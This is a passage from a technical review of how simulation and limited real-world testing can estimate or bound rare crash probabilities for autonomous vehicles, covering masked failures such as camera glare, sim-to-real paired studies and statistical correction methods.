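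Once engineers suspect a mechanism, they can add it to the simulator. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes simulations in which the car's perception misses real objects or detects objects that do not exist. When these errors had a probability of 50%, the odds of an accident were 8.53 times as high as without them. A 50% probability of error is far higher than anyone would accept in a working car, so the result shows how much harm such errors can do but does not estimate how often they cause real cars to crash.

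The same technique can separate a missing glare collision from a masked one if engineers know how often glare blinds the camera. Suppose glare blinds it in one of every 100,000 cut-ins, and engineers simulate 10,000 cut-ins with a blinded camera. If 1,000 of them end in a collision, the probability of a glare collision is 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶, and the original simulator was masking it. If none do, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁵ × 3 × 10⁻⁴ = 3 × 10⁻⁹, which is negligible for most purposes.

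Both conclusions require the injected blindness to resemble real glare, including how long it lasts. They also depend on the one in 100,000 figure, which has to come from real measurements. Incident reports alone cannot supply it. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* points out that published reports of missed detections are not adjusted for how much the cars were driven, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

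A differently built simulator can reveal a mechanism that nobody thought to inject. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping system on the same 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. Either Udacity masked a real failure or the other two produced a false one, and the three outcomes alone are not enough to tell which.

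Sorokin and colleagues call a failure valid if it occurs in every simulator they use and invalid if it occurs in only some. Their search method runs each test in several simulators and gives less priority to tests on which the simulators disagree. Of the failures it found, 70% were valid, compared with 47% when they searched with one simulator.

This makes sense for engineers who want to spend their time on failures they can reproduce, but it is risky for anyone looking for masked events. If only BeamNG models the tyres well enough to show a real skid, the other two simulators will produce different results, and the method will treat the skid as invalid. An analyst estimating a probability should probably examine differences between simulators first, since they are the clearest sign that at least one simulator is wrong.

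Agreement between simulators is reassuring only if they omit different things. Suppose each of two simulators has a 20% chance of omitting glare. If those chances are independent, the probability that both omit it is 4%, and clean runs in both would reduce the analyst's belief in world B from 5% to about 0.2%. If both omit glare for the same reason, clean runs in both would reduce that belief only to 1%, the same as clean runs in one. The camera and radar with a common power fault have the same problem.

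Researchers also tend to use the same few simulators. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* counts 21 studies that used CARLA and 12 that used LGSVL, which its developer has discontinued. No other simulator on its list was used in more than five studies. A second test of a car in CARLA, even in a different laboratory, still omits whatever CARLA does not simulate.

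### A mechanism that nobody suspects

Oliver and colleagues studied when a model can justify predictions about unobserved quantities. In their approach, the modeller starts from reliable physical laws, identifies the less reliable formulas inserted into them, and represents the possible error in each formula directly. The modeller then fits the model to experiments, checks that it could plausibly have produced the data, and examines whether the prediction depends on anything the experiments did not test. This is stricter than comparing simulated and measured output, because a model can match every measurement and still be wrong about something the prediction depends on.

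They illustrate this with a weight attached to a spring and a damper, which slows the weight's motion. The modeller has recordings for weights of 1 and 2 units and wants the maximum speed of a weight of 5 units. The standard formula assumes that the damper always resists motion in the same way. In one version of the example, someone notices that the damper gets warm as it moves, which probably changes the thickness of the fluid inside. The formula does not represent this heat. The modeller learns why the formula is wrong by noticing the heat in the real device.

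A simple experiment can easily miss such a dependence. Oliver and colleagues describe a formula that omits a variable because nobody realised it mattered. The variable may have no effect in the simple tests used to fit the formula. More complicated tests may include the variable but still miss the error because they measure something the formula barely affects. For the car, engineers might test the camera indoors under steady lamps and then test the complete car at noon. Both tests could agree perfectly with the simulator without revealing anything about low sun.

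Oliver and colleagues conclude that if nobody has recognised a phenomenon, the modeller cannot detect that the model lacks something or tell that the experiments were inadequate. Checks on simulators also fail to detect a missing mechanism if nobody suspects it and every available simulator omits it. Engineers cannot inject a mechanism they have not thought of, and inspectors are unlikely to notice its absence. Rerunning a simulation with its first failure removed reveals only what the simulator already contains, and using another simulator helps only if its developers included the mechanism.

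Real operation can reveal a masked event, because the real car has the lens coating whether or not anyone has thought about it. Oliver and colleagues consider experiments on the system of interest particularly valuable because they can reveal phenomena that nobody anticipated. But if the glare collision happens once in a million cut-ins, a test programme of 1,000 real cut-ins has only a 0.1% chance of producing one. Testing at sunset would raise that chance considerably, but the engineers would have no reason to choose sunset unless they already suspected glare.

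## How often do simulation and reality disagree about failures?

A simulator can miss failures that occur in real operation. Engineers can test for such failures directly with paired runs, in which they run the same scenario once in simulation and once in reality. Many researchers study the gap between simulated and real driving, but few compare failures.

### What researchers compare

Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 179 (76%) try to narrow the gap and 132 (56%) measure it, including 76 that do both. Their measurements fall mainly into four families:

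| Measurement | Studies | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data and perception | 107 | how reliably software detects objects in simulated and real images |
| Driving behaviour | 96 | speed, or the path the car follows |
| Vehicle dynamics | 37 | acceleration and steering |
| Safety outcomes | 34 | collisions and time-to-collision |

Only 61 studies use more than one of these families, and three use all four. Collision rates appear in 26 studies, or about one in nine.

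A difference between simulated and real images changes a test result only if it changes what the car detects, how it then brakes, and whether it crashes, so comparing images alone is not enough. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images may leave the driving unchanged, while a small timing error can change the result of a run close to the braking limit. In the near miss in the first cut-in example, the car had a 15-metre gap and needed 14.7 metres. If the real car reacts 0.05 seconds later than the simulated one, it needs another 0.4 metres and crashes, and comparing images would not reveal the delay. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many studies had traced an error through detection and braking to the crash result.

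Using real components is also not enough to establish whether simulation and reality disagree about failures. In 55 studies, the real side of the comparison has a real scene, real sensing and real vehicle control, but five of these studies use recordings instead of physical tests. A recording can be used to check whether a simulated camera produces accurate images, but not what happens after the car brakes, because the recorded scene does not react. A physical car that brakes for a simulated vehicle does react, but if the test gives the car that vehicle's exact position, it can't detect failures caused by glare blinding the camera.

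### False alarms and missed failures

Running the same scenario in simulation and in reality has four possible outcomes. Both runs can be safe, both can fail, only the simulated run can fail (a false alarm), or only the real run can fail (a missed failure). Lambertenghi and colleagues call for new collections of these paired runs that report the count of each outcome, with separate results for routine scenarios and for those near the limit.

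The two kinds of disagreement have very different effects on a small probability. Let c be the share of simulated failures that also happen in reality, and m the share of safe simulated runs whose real counterparts fail. If the scenarios come from the real operating distribution, then

p_real = c × p_sim + m × (1 − p_sim).

Suppose p_sim is 10⁻⁸. If every simulated failure is a false alarm, c is zero and the first term drops from 10⁻⁸ to zero. But if one in a million safe simulated runs corresponds to a real crash, m is 10⁻⁶ and p_real is about 100 times p_sim, whatever the value of c.

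Researchers can estimate c fairly easily by finding failures in simulation and repeating them in reality. Estimating m is much harder because nearly all simulated runs are safe, and nothing in the simulated record shows which of them to repeat.

An overall agreement rate is even less informative than c. Suppose the simulated car and the real car each fail in one scenario in a million, but never in the same scenario. Simulation and reality then agree on 99.9998% of scenarios, even though the simulator predicts none of the real failures.

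### Simulated failures on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated scenarios with a full-size self-driving car at a test facility in California. The simulation used a digital copy of the site built from laser scans and photographs. In the scenario, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed at 1 metre per second and hesitated partway. A search program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The team then ran representative safe and unsafe cases on the track with a dummy as the pedestrian.

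When simulated failures were repeated on the track, five of eight runs (62.5%) were also unsafe, and in one of those five the car hit the dummy. On the track, 93.3% of the cases that were safe in simulation were also safe. The smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian differed between simulation and track even for the same test.

These results support using simulation to choose track tests, but they measure disagreement only roughly. With five of eight failures confirmed, the 95% interval for c runs from 24% to 91%. If the 93.3% represents 14 safe runs out of 15, the interval for m runs from 0.2% to 32%.

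Simulator error may not explain all of the disagreement. Fremont and colleagues found that repeated simulations of the same case differed because the driving software did not behave identically each time, although these differences were smaller than those between simulation and track. If a scenario near the safety limit fails half the time in both simulation and reality, a single pair of runs will disagree half the time, even if the simulator is perfect. Engineers have to repeat both the simulated and real runs several times to separate this variation from simulator error.

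Checking a simulated failure against recorded data can be cheaper than reproducing it on a test track. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) take a scenario in which the system failed in simulation and search a labelled collection of real sensor data for matching scenes. If the system also fails on the real data, the failure is probably not an artefact of the synthetic images. This works only if the collection contains the scenario. If the relevant conditions occur in one cut-in in ten million, a collection of 100,000 cut-ins has a 1% chance of including them.

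The method also starts from simulated failures, so it can identify false alarms but does not look for failures that the simulator missed. A recorded scene doesn't react to the car, so it can show that the software misreads the scene but not that the car would then crash.

### Small cars and a robot arm

Small vehicles can fail repeatedly without hurting anyone, so it is practical to compare more failures. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested three neural networks that steer by camera on a 1/16-scale car and in a simulator designed to match it. They gave the simulated camera the same field of view, aperture and focal length as the real one, and calibrated the steering so the same command produced the same angle. The car drove alone on a closed track, and leaving the track counted as a failure.

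The steering commands were statistically indistinguishable in simulation and reality, but the paths the car followed differed. Each steering error changes the next camera image, so a comparison of single commands can miss differences that build up as the car drives. Stocco and colleagues conclude that testing a network on separate images is not a substitute for testing it while it drives.

They then tested how the networks coped with disturbed camera images, in a comparison that included 642 simulations. When they corrupted the images, the real car failed more often and more severely than the simulated one, so the simulator understated the risk. It overstated the risk from adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered to make a network err, because the simulated car was easier to mislead than the real one. The two cars' failures on these examples did not correlate.

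The real results also depended partly on simulation. The small car could not measure its position on the track, so Stocco and colleagues estimated it from the camera images with another neural network, which they trained on simulated images converted to look real. They compared its estimates with positions that people had determined, but any remaining error could make a safe run look like a failure or hide an actual failure.

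In a more recent hardware study, simulation missed most real failures. Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, tested a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block to a target and a small racing car that follows a winding path. For each system, they trained one statistical model on simulation data alone and another on simulation data plus a few hardware runs. The models predicted whether a run would fail from its conditions, such as the block's starting position or the car's speed. The team then compared the predictions with 20 further hardware runs per system:

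| System | Training data | Real failures predicted | Real successes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | simulation only | 11% | 91% |
| Robot arm | simulation and 20 hardware runs | 89% | 82% |
| Racing car | simulation only | 36% | 100% |
| Racing car | simulation and 30 hardware runs | 100% | 100% |

The percentages reported for the arm are consistent with nine failures and eleven successes. With those counts, the model trained on simulation alone would have labelled eight of the nine real failures as safe. The model trained with hardware data would have missed one, but raised two false alarms instead of one.

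The missed failures had simple causes. The arm simulation moved the tip freely across a plane, but the real arm could not reach every position. The car simulation left out the tyres' sideways slip, which mattered at high speed. Parashar and colleagues knew that the car slipped, but not at what speed the slip began to matter.

The choice of hardware runs probably mattered as much as their number. Parashar and colleagues used them to test conditions that simulation had classified as safe, where any missed failures had to be. Many safety tests instead repeat simulated failures on hardware, which confirms known problems but can't reveal failures that the simulator misses.

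### The same tests in two simulators

Running a scenario in two simulators costs much less than running it on a track, and shows how far a test result depends on the simulator. In 2020, Borg and colleagues repeated tests of a driver-assistance system in two industrial simulators. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that conclusions from a single simulator are unreliable.

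*SimFusion* tested two driving systems that also run on real research vehicles, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, using 592 scenarios run in both low-fidelity and high-fidelity simulators. The low-fidelity simulators simplified how vehicles sense and move. For example, one gave the car the exact positions of all obstacles, while its high-fidelity counterpart simulated laser-scanner measurements. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

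Nearly all of this agreement concerned safe runs. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators, so of the scenarios that failed in at least one, only about 7% failed in both for Autoware Mini and about 4% for FrenetiX. The team used a search program as well as random sampling to get enough failures, so these percentages don't describe ordinary driving.

It is unclear whether the low-fidelity simulators more often missed failures or raised false alarms. Sorokin and colleagues write that missed failures were more common, but their percentages imply the opposite. The high-fidelity simulators confirmed only 6.5% of the low-fidelity failures for one system and 9.3% for the other, while the low-fidelity simulators found 11.3% and 25.4% of the high-fidelity failures.

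In one cut-in test, a time-to-collision below 0.5 seconds counted as a failure. Six searches in the low-fidelity simulator ran 3,675 tests and found no failure that the high-fidelity simulator confirmed. Searches in the high-fidelity simulator each found about 129 failures in an average of 320 tests. The low-fidelity simulator ran roughly twice as many tests in the same time, but it could not reproduce the failures.

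SimFusion combines a detailed simulator with a less detailed one that needs less compute. It trains a classifier to predict whether the two will agree on a scenario, and uses the less detailed simulator only when the classifier predicts agreement. SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as searching with the detailed simulator alone, and used 31% fewer detailed simulations.

This classifier's mistakes matter more than its speed for estimating a probability. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of tests that had passed in the less detailed simulator, and that the method had therefore never run in the detailed one, and reran them in the detailed simulator. There, 20% of the sampled emergency-braking tests and 16% of the FrenetiX tests failed. These rates are estimates of m, with the detailed simulator in place of reality. The tests come from a search for dangerous scenarios, so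 m would be much lower in ordinary driving, but the classifier had predicted that the two simulators would agree on these tests.

The detailed simulator is also an approximation. For Autoware Mini, it updated every 0.15 seconds, and a car closing at 8 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in that time. A failure that appears in both simulators may still not happen on a road, and both simulators may omit the same mechanism.

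### What makes a failure depend on fidelity?

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) changed one aspect of a simulator at a time in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*. In their scenario, a car approached a crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second while a pedestrian tried to cross. They used adaptive stress testing, which trains an agent to cause likely collisions, to find a collision in a simplified simulator, and then tried to reproduce it in a more detailed one. They started the detailed simulation shortly before the collision, looked for small changes that would still cause one, and gradually moved the starting point back to the beginning of the run.

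The table compares the number of detailed simulation steps this took with the number needed to find a collision without help from the simplified simulator:

| Simplification | Steps without help | Steps starting from the simplified collision |
|---|---|---|
| Time step of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 44,800 | 15,230 |
| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 2,840 |
| No filter to smooth the pedestrian's measured position | 44,800 | 2,750 |

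The counts exclude between 25,600 and 112,000 steps in the simplified simulator, which the method assumes take much less computation. The counts suggest that rounding and the missing filter changed the collisions only slightly, while the longer time step changed them more. The evidence is thin because the table reports only one result for each method and simplification.

If the method cannot reproduce a collision after moving the starting point back five times in a row, it rejects the collision as spurious. This saves computing time, but it assumes the detailed simulator is right. Koren and colleagues measured how much work it takes to transfer a failure between simulators, not how often the simulators disagree, so their results give no value for c or m.

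### Simulators learned from data

Engineers write most simulators by hand, but neural networks trained on recordings can now generate traffic, camera images or both. Lambertenghi and colleagues count 41 studies that generate or modify sensor data and scenes, mostly with image-generating networks. They count another 29 that model the behaviour of other road users, some with learned models.

A common way to check generated images is to compare the statistics of a large set with those of real images. Eighteen studies in the review use such measures. These measures assess average appearance, so a generator that renders ordinary streets very well but never produces low sun can still score well.

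Learned simulators also have a problem when the tested car does something the recorded car did not. Suppose the recorded driver stayed in lane behind a lorry, but the tested car changes lanes. The simulator then has to fill in what was beside the lorry and how the driver behind would react. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a match with the recording does not show that these additions are accurate.

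A *world model* is a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, often as video. Waymo has announced one that generates data for several sensors. For such models, Lambertenghi and colleagues call for checks on new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors, using data not used in training. These checks would improve on comparing images, but a world model could pass them all on ordinary scenes and still produce collisions at the wrong rate, because none measures how often failures happen.

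Some learned traffic models have undergone more demanding tests. Yan and colleagues checked only average speeds, but Chen and colleagues checked the crash rate, though probably with only a few simulated crashes. Liu and colleagues also checked crashes, and their model predicted the real crash frequency poorly.

Even a simulator that matched ordinary crash rates would have been checked only at rates far higher than those considered here. The real rate in the comparison by Chen and colleagues was about two crashes per million miles, over a hundred times the rate of one per 100 million kilometres. Those crashes also involved mostly human drivers, whose mistakes may differ from those of an automated car.

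### From common failures to one in 100 million

Researchers chose or provoked most of the failures in these comparisons. Fremont and colleagues selected cases from a scenario in which a pedestrian hesitates in front of a turning car, and Stocco and colleagues disturbed the camera images. Nearly half of the robot arm's test runs failed. None of the paired comparisons used scenarios sampled from a measured operating distribution, so their values of c and m cannot be used directly in the formula for p_real. For example, the track test's m of about 7% does not mean that a car has an unsafe encounter in 7% of its journeys.

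Small samples of real runs reliably reveal only the common failures that a simulator misses. Twenty independent hardware runs have a 95% chance of revealing such a failure only if it occurs in at least 14% of the conditions tested. Limited reach and tyre slip were common enough for Parashar and colleagues to find.

An engineer who wants to show with paired runs that missed failures add no more than 10⁻⁸ to the failure probability needs about 300 million pairs without a missed failure, by the 3/n rule. If the real car never crashed in those runs, the real runs alone would support the claim that p_real is below 10⁻⁸, and the simulation would have been unnecessary.

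Fewer pairs are enough if the engineer can show that all the missed failures occur in a small, known set of conditions. If that set makes up one in 10,000 cut-ins, missed failures may occur in at most one in 10,000 of the cut-ins within it. About 30,000 failure-free pairs from the set can support that limit. However, those pairs provide no evidence that the rest of the operating distribution is free of missed failures.

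A disagreement rate measured on common failures may also be wrong for rare ones, since small simulator errors have a larger relative effect in the tail. The direction of the error can change too. In the small-car tests, the simulator understated failures from corrupted images and overstated those from adversarial ones. An engineer who compared only adversarial failures and lowered the simulator's estimates to match would have made the estimate for corrupted images worse.

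## Can real-world data correct or bound the simulator's error?

Paired runs measure the simulator's error directly, so they can also correct its estimate. Let d be the probability that a real run fails while its simulated counterpart is safe, which is the second term in the earlier formula for p_real. The first term, the probability that both runs fail, cannot exceed p_sim, so

p_real ≤ p_sim + d.

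This holds for any simulator if the scenarios come from the real operating distribution. Engineers can measure p_sim as precisely as their computing budget allows, but they need real runs to measure d. If n pairs contain no missed failure, d is at most 3/n with 95% confidence, so a bound of 10⁻⁸ takes the 300 million pairs calculated earlier. Each pair includes a real run, so this takes no fewer real runs than testing the car without a simulator.

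After n real runs without a collision, no analysis can report an upper bound much below 3/n if the bound must be correct in at least 95% of cases, whatever the simulator leaves out. Adding simulated runs does not change this. Suppose glare causes a collision with probability q per real cut-in, and the simulator omits this effect. If q is slightly below 3/n, there is a more than 5% chance that n real cut-ins contain no glare collision. The real and simulated data would then look exactly as they would if glare were harmless. A method that reports a bound below q from such data will therefore be wrong in more than 5% of cases.

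A smaller bound requires a further assumption about how simulation and reality are related. The available methods differ mainly in what they assume.

### Correcting an average with a few real runs

*Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few accurate measurements. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots under the name SureSim. They simulate every scenario and run a random selection of n scenarios on the real robot as well. If fᵢ is the simulated score and Yᵢ the real one, the estimate is

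(average of fᵢ over all simulated runs) + (average of Yᵢ − fᵢ over the paired runs).

The second average measures the simulator's bias and removes it, so the estimate is correct on average even if the simulator is poor.

A test of this method used a robot arm that had to pick up toy kitchen items and place them correctly, with each attempt scored from 0 to 1. With 60 real trials alone, the 90% interval for the average score was 0.187 wide. Adding 700 simulated trials narrowed it to 0.16, which reduced the number of real trials needed for a given interval width by over a quarter. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72. For a second control program, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was about a fifth. In a set of easier starting positions, the correlation was close to zero and simulation did not help.

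Additional simulated trials narrow the interval only up to a point. In one test it stopped shrinking within 5,000 additional trials, because having only 60 differences limited how precisely the simulator's bias could be estimated. The guarantee also requires all scenarios to come from the same distribution, but Badithela and colleagues took the objects for the additional simulations from a separate collection because no large set of real objects with matching digital models exists.

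The same formula works for failures if a failed run scores 1 and a safe run scores 0. For rare failures, the variance of the correction is proportional to how often the two outcomes disagree, which is

p_real + p_sim − 2c × p_sim,

where c is again the share of simulated failures that also happen in reality. With real runs alone, the variance is proportional to p_real. The correction therefore saves real runs only if c is above one half. In the track test with the hesitating pedestrian, five of eight simulated failures were confirmed, but detailed simulators confirmed fewer than one in ten failures from simpler ones.

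Even with a very good simulator, estimating p_real takes many real runs. If p_sim and p_real are both 10⁻⁸ and c is 0.9, the correction cuts the number of real runs needed for a relative error of 10% from ten billion to two billion.

If none of the paired runs fails, the correction is zero and the estimate is p_sim, which does not include the masked glare collision. SureSim's interval still allows for that collision, because its guarantee holds for small samples and without assumptions about the simulator. An interval based on the normal distribution would not allow for it, because its width depends on how much the differences vary, and here they are all zero.

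*Risk Estimation Fidelity*, which Zhao and colleagues proposed as a pass mark for simulators, has this weakness. A simulator passes with tolerance ε and confidence 1 − α if

P(|p̂_sim − p̂_real| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where p̂_real is an estimate from road tests. If the simulator does not pass, engineers run more simulations, then improve the simulator and try again. Once it passes, they simulate many more scenarios and widen the resulting interval by ε on each side.

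In Zhao and colleagues' invented example, a near miss counts as a failure. The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). These results give 83% confidence that the real and simulated rates differ by no more than two percentage points, the chosen tolerance. Doubling the number of simulations raises the confidence to 91%, still short of the required 95%. An improved simulator with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs meets the 95% requirement. After 50,000 more simulations, the widened 90% interval for the real near-miss rate runs from 0.7% to 5.0%.

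The 500 road scenarios alone give a 90% interval of about 2.1% to 4.7%, which is narrower at both ends. The simulations would improve on that interval only with a smaller tolerance, and certifying a smaller tolerance takes more road data. The procedure also lets engineers adjust the simulator repeatedly against the same 500 road scenarios, so the simulator may pass partly because it was tuned to that sample.

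When failures are very rare, the test can pass a simulator that reproduces none of them. If neither the real nor the simulated record contains a failure, both estimates and their estimated variances are zero, so the simulator passes at any tolerance. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation does not hold for failures this rare and leave the case to future work.

### Reusing the record of an older version

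Engineers usually have far more real data on the software already in service than on its replacement. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use the old version's record to test a new version that they trained in simulation. Their method, Dejavu, applies importance sampling to actions. Each step of a recorded run gets a weight, which is the product, over all steps so far, of

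(probability that the new version takes the recorded action) / (probability that the old version takes it).

The weighted costs estimate the new version's real-world cost before anyone deploys it. Dejavu approves the new version only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is below a fixed limit. It also divides the allowed error probability among all future updates. In the experiments, this kept the chance of ever deploying a version whose average cost exceeded the limit to at most 10%.

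Dejavu uses the simulator only to train the new version. If the simulator is inaccurate, Dejavu may need more data or reject more versions, but its guarantee does not change. Tangri and Calliess tested this on three benchmark tasks with deliberately optimistic training simulators. Dejavu met its guarantee in all three and earned more reward than the other safe methods, although the "production" environments were also simulations.

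The added assumption is that the old version sometimes takes every action the new one would take, and not much less often than the new one would. Records of a car that always brakes at 40 metres don't show what happens when a car waits until 30. To meet this assumption, software that always responds to the same situation in the same way would have to vary its actions slightly at random, which a car manufacturer might be reluctant to allow. Dejavu caps very large weights, which makes the new version look safer than it is whenever the cap takes effect. Engineers can detect this because the average weight then falls below 1.

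Dejavu bounds an average penalty that gives later events less weight, so it does not directly bound a crash probability. It also needs a lot of data when the limit is very low. If a crash has a penalty of 1 and the limit is 10⁻⁸, Tangri and Calliess's formula implies that a test at the 5% level needs at least about 600 million recorded runs on average. A shorter record cannot meet the limit, so a glare collision that the simulator masks and the record happens not to contain does not make the guarantee false.

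### Replacing the simulated camera with measured errors

Engineers can also use real data inside the simulator. A *perception-error model* replaces the simulated camera images and the software that interprets them, and reproduces the mistakes the software made on real images.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, ran an object detector on KITTI, a public collection of street images, and recorded which of 37,498 labelled obstacles it detected. They then trained a small neural network to predict detection from 14 numbers that describe the obstacle's type, position and orientation and how much of it is hidden. During simulation, the network uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the detector finds the obstacle at each time step. The simulator does not need to draw images, so unrealistic images cannot distort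 the result.

In one test, a car followed another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind, until the front car braked sharply. Ten thousand ordinary runs produced no crash. With importance sampling, 52 of the final 100 runs crashed, and the estimated crash probability was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error of 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

This number is so small mainly because the simulation multiplies the probabilities of successive misses. The car crashes only if the detector misses the vehicle in many consecutive images, and the simulation draws each miss independently once the 14 numbers are known. Innes and Ramamoorthy illustrate the effect with a detector that misses 1% of images. If a crash takes 20 misses in a row, its probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

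Real misses are unlikely to be independent. If low sun blinds the camera in one image, it will probably still do so a twentieth of a second later. Suppose glare blinds the camera for long enough to cause a crash in one approach out of ten million. The crash probability is then at least 10⁻⁷, 20 million times the estimate. The network learned from one obstacle at a time, so it could not learn how long a miss lasts.

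The method assumes that the chosen variables account for all differences in the detector's error rate. Innes and Ramamoorthy say this is probably untrue of their 14, which leave out weather, time of day and reflections from the road. When given a detected obstacle and a missed one, the network assigned the detected one a higher probability of detection 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If KITTI contains misses caused by glare, the network spreads them over all lighting conditions as isolated errors. If it contains none, the simulated detector keeps its ordinary detection rate even when the car drives into low sun.

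With continuous recordings, engineers could add lighting to the model's variables and measure how long misses last. The model would then be much more credible for glare, but not for causes that nobody has included.

### Assuming that the error changes gradually

A few real tests can bound the simulator's error under many untested conditions if that error changes gradually from one condition to the next. The usual form of this assumption is the *Lipschitz condition*, which says that the error changes by at most L for each unit of change in the conditions. If every condition lies within distance r of a tested one, the error under any condition is at most the error measured at the nearest tested condition plus L × r.

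Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, use this condition to bound the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. Their *simulation-gap function* gives a limit for each state x and command u:

gap(x, u) = fitted error + L × r + allowance for random variation.

They applied it to a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller designed with an earlier gap function that ignored the simulator's randomness collided in 44 of 1,000 runs, while one designed with the new function had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

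The 95.95% guarantee that Sangeerth and colleagues give for this result is a confidence level for the robot's average path. It does not mean that 95.95% of individual runs are safe, and it does not bound the probability of rare collisions. By the 3/n rule, that probability could be as high as 0.3% even after the 1,000 runs without a collision.

Sangeerth and colleagues used no real robot, and they leave it to future work to measure the gap between simulation and reality using real-world data. Their test plan would be hard to carry out on hardware because it calls for 1,000 repetitions of each of 441 commands from every starting state. Covering the robot's positions and directions at the spacing they chose takes at least about five million starting states.

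With one or two variables, the approach can save a lot of testing. Suppose engineers measure stopping distances on a track at speeds 5 metres per second apart, and the real car never stops more than 5 centimetres past the simulated distance. They assume that this error changes by at most 2 centimetres for each metre per second. Every speed in the tested range is within 2.5 metres per second of a tested one, so the error across that range is at most 5 + 2.5 × 2 = 10 centimetres.

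Engineers can now count every simulated run that comes within 10 centimetres of a collision as a failure. In the earlier example, the car crashed if it overestimated the gap by more than 2.81 metres, and p_sim was 10⁻⁸. The 10-centimetre margin lowers that limit to 2.71 metres and raises the probability to 3 × 10⁻⁸. If everything else in the simulator is right, this is an upper bound on p_real, and it requires only a handful of track tests instead of 100 million real cut-ins. The bound is only this tight when the possible error is small. With a possible error of half a metre, it rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

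Glare can violate the assumption because a camera may suddenly stop detecting a vehicle when the sun drops by one more degree. Engineers can estimate L from their tests, as Sangeerth and colleagues do, but the estimate will not reflect a jump that the tests missed. If the sun's angle is not one of the variables, the bound does not account for it.

### Extending paired extremes into the tail

Ship designers have both fast, approximate programs and slow, more accurate ones for predicting how far a ship will roll in heavy seas. Brown and Pipiras (2019), in *On extending multifidelity uncertainty quantification methods from non-rare to rare problems*, combine two such programs to estimate the probability of a roll that the accurate one has never produced. If X is the largest roll in the accurate program and Xₛ the largest in the fast one under the same waves, then

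P(X > x) = P(Xₛ > y) + P(X > x, Xₛ ≤ y) − P(X ≤ x, Xₛ > y).

The second term is d, defined with the accurate program in place of reality, and the third is the probability of a false alarm. The threshold y for the fast program can differ from x, as the collision limit did in the braking example.

The fast program can run long enough to estimate the first term by counting. The other two involve events too rare to count, so Brown and Pipiras fit a joint extreme value distribution to the largest paired values and extend it to the threshold. In addition to the assumptions of ordinary extrapolation, this method assumes that the extremes of the two programs remain related as the fitted distribution describes.

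They illustrated the method with ten hours of artificial data from two versions of an equation that models a rolling ship. They divided the data into 39 blocks, none of which contained a roll above the target. The joint estimate varied less from sample to sample than one based on the accurate version alone. However, their fitted curve implies a probability of about 0.4% per block, so the target was only about seven times rarer than one event in 39 blocks. The comparison of the two estimates also treated the fitted curve as the truth, so it does not test whether the curve has the right form.

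Brown and Pipiras then tried two actual ship-motion programs, but the extreme rolls in one were too weakly related to those in the other for the method to be worth using. *Parametric Multi-Fidelity Monte Carlo Estimation With Applications to Extremes*, by Kim, Brown and Pipiras (2024), shows that when a faster source helps to estimate an average from an accurate one, the variance of the estimate can fall at best to 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the two sources. A correlation of 0.9 can reduce the variance to 19%, but a correlation of 0.5 only to 75%. The paper also extends the approach to fitted extreme value curves, which can extrapolate beyond the data if the chosen type of curve is correct.

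A strong overall correlation can also hide a weak relationship in the tail. Suppose simulated and real performance measures are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. About 54% of the worst 1% of runs in simulation are also in the worst 1% in reality. For the worst 10⁻⁸ of runs, the share falls to about 19%. A curve that assumes the same agreement at that level as among common near misses would therefore miss most of the real failures there. *Design loads for wave impacts* (2025) notes that existing methods for predicting extreme wave loads generally do not fully capture how the extremes of low-fidelity and high-fidelity models depend on each other.

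For the car, the real runs would replace the accurate program. If all the paired near misses come from late braking, the joint curve describes only late braking in both records, so its estimate is the same whether or not glare can cause a collision.

### What 1,000 real cut-ins can support

The methods differ most clearly when they use the same data. Suppose engineers have 1,000 real cut-ins without a failure, and the simulator masks a glare collision that is also absent from the real record. The table shows how small a 95% upper bound each method could report:

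| Method | Added assumption | Smallest possible bound | Allows for the glare collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired runs or SureSim | none about the simulator | about 0.3% | yes |
| Dejavu | the old version sometimes takes the new version's actions | about 0.6% (average cost) | yes |
| Risk Estimation Fidelity | the normal approximation holds | no lower limit | no |
| Perception-error model | the chosen variables explain the errors | no lower limit | no |
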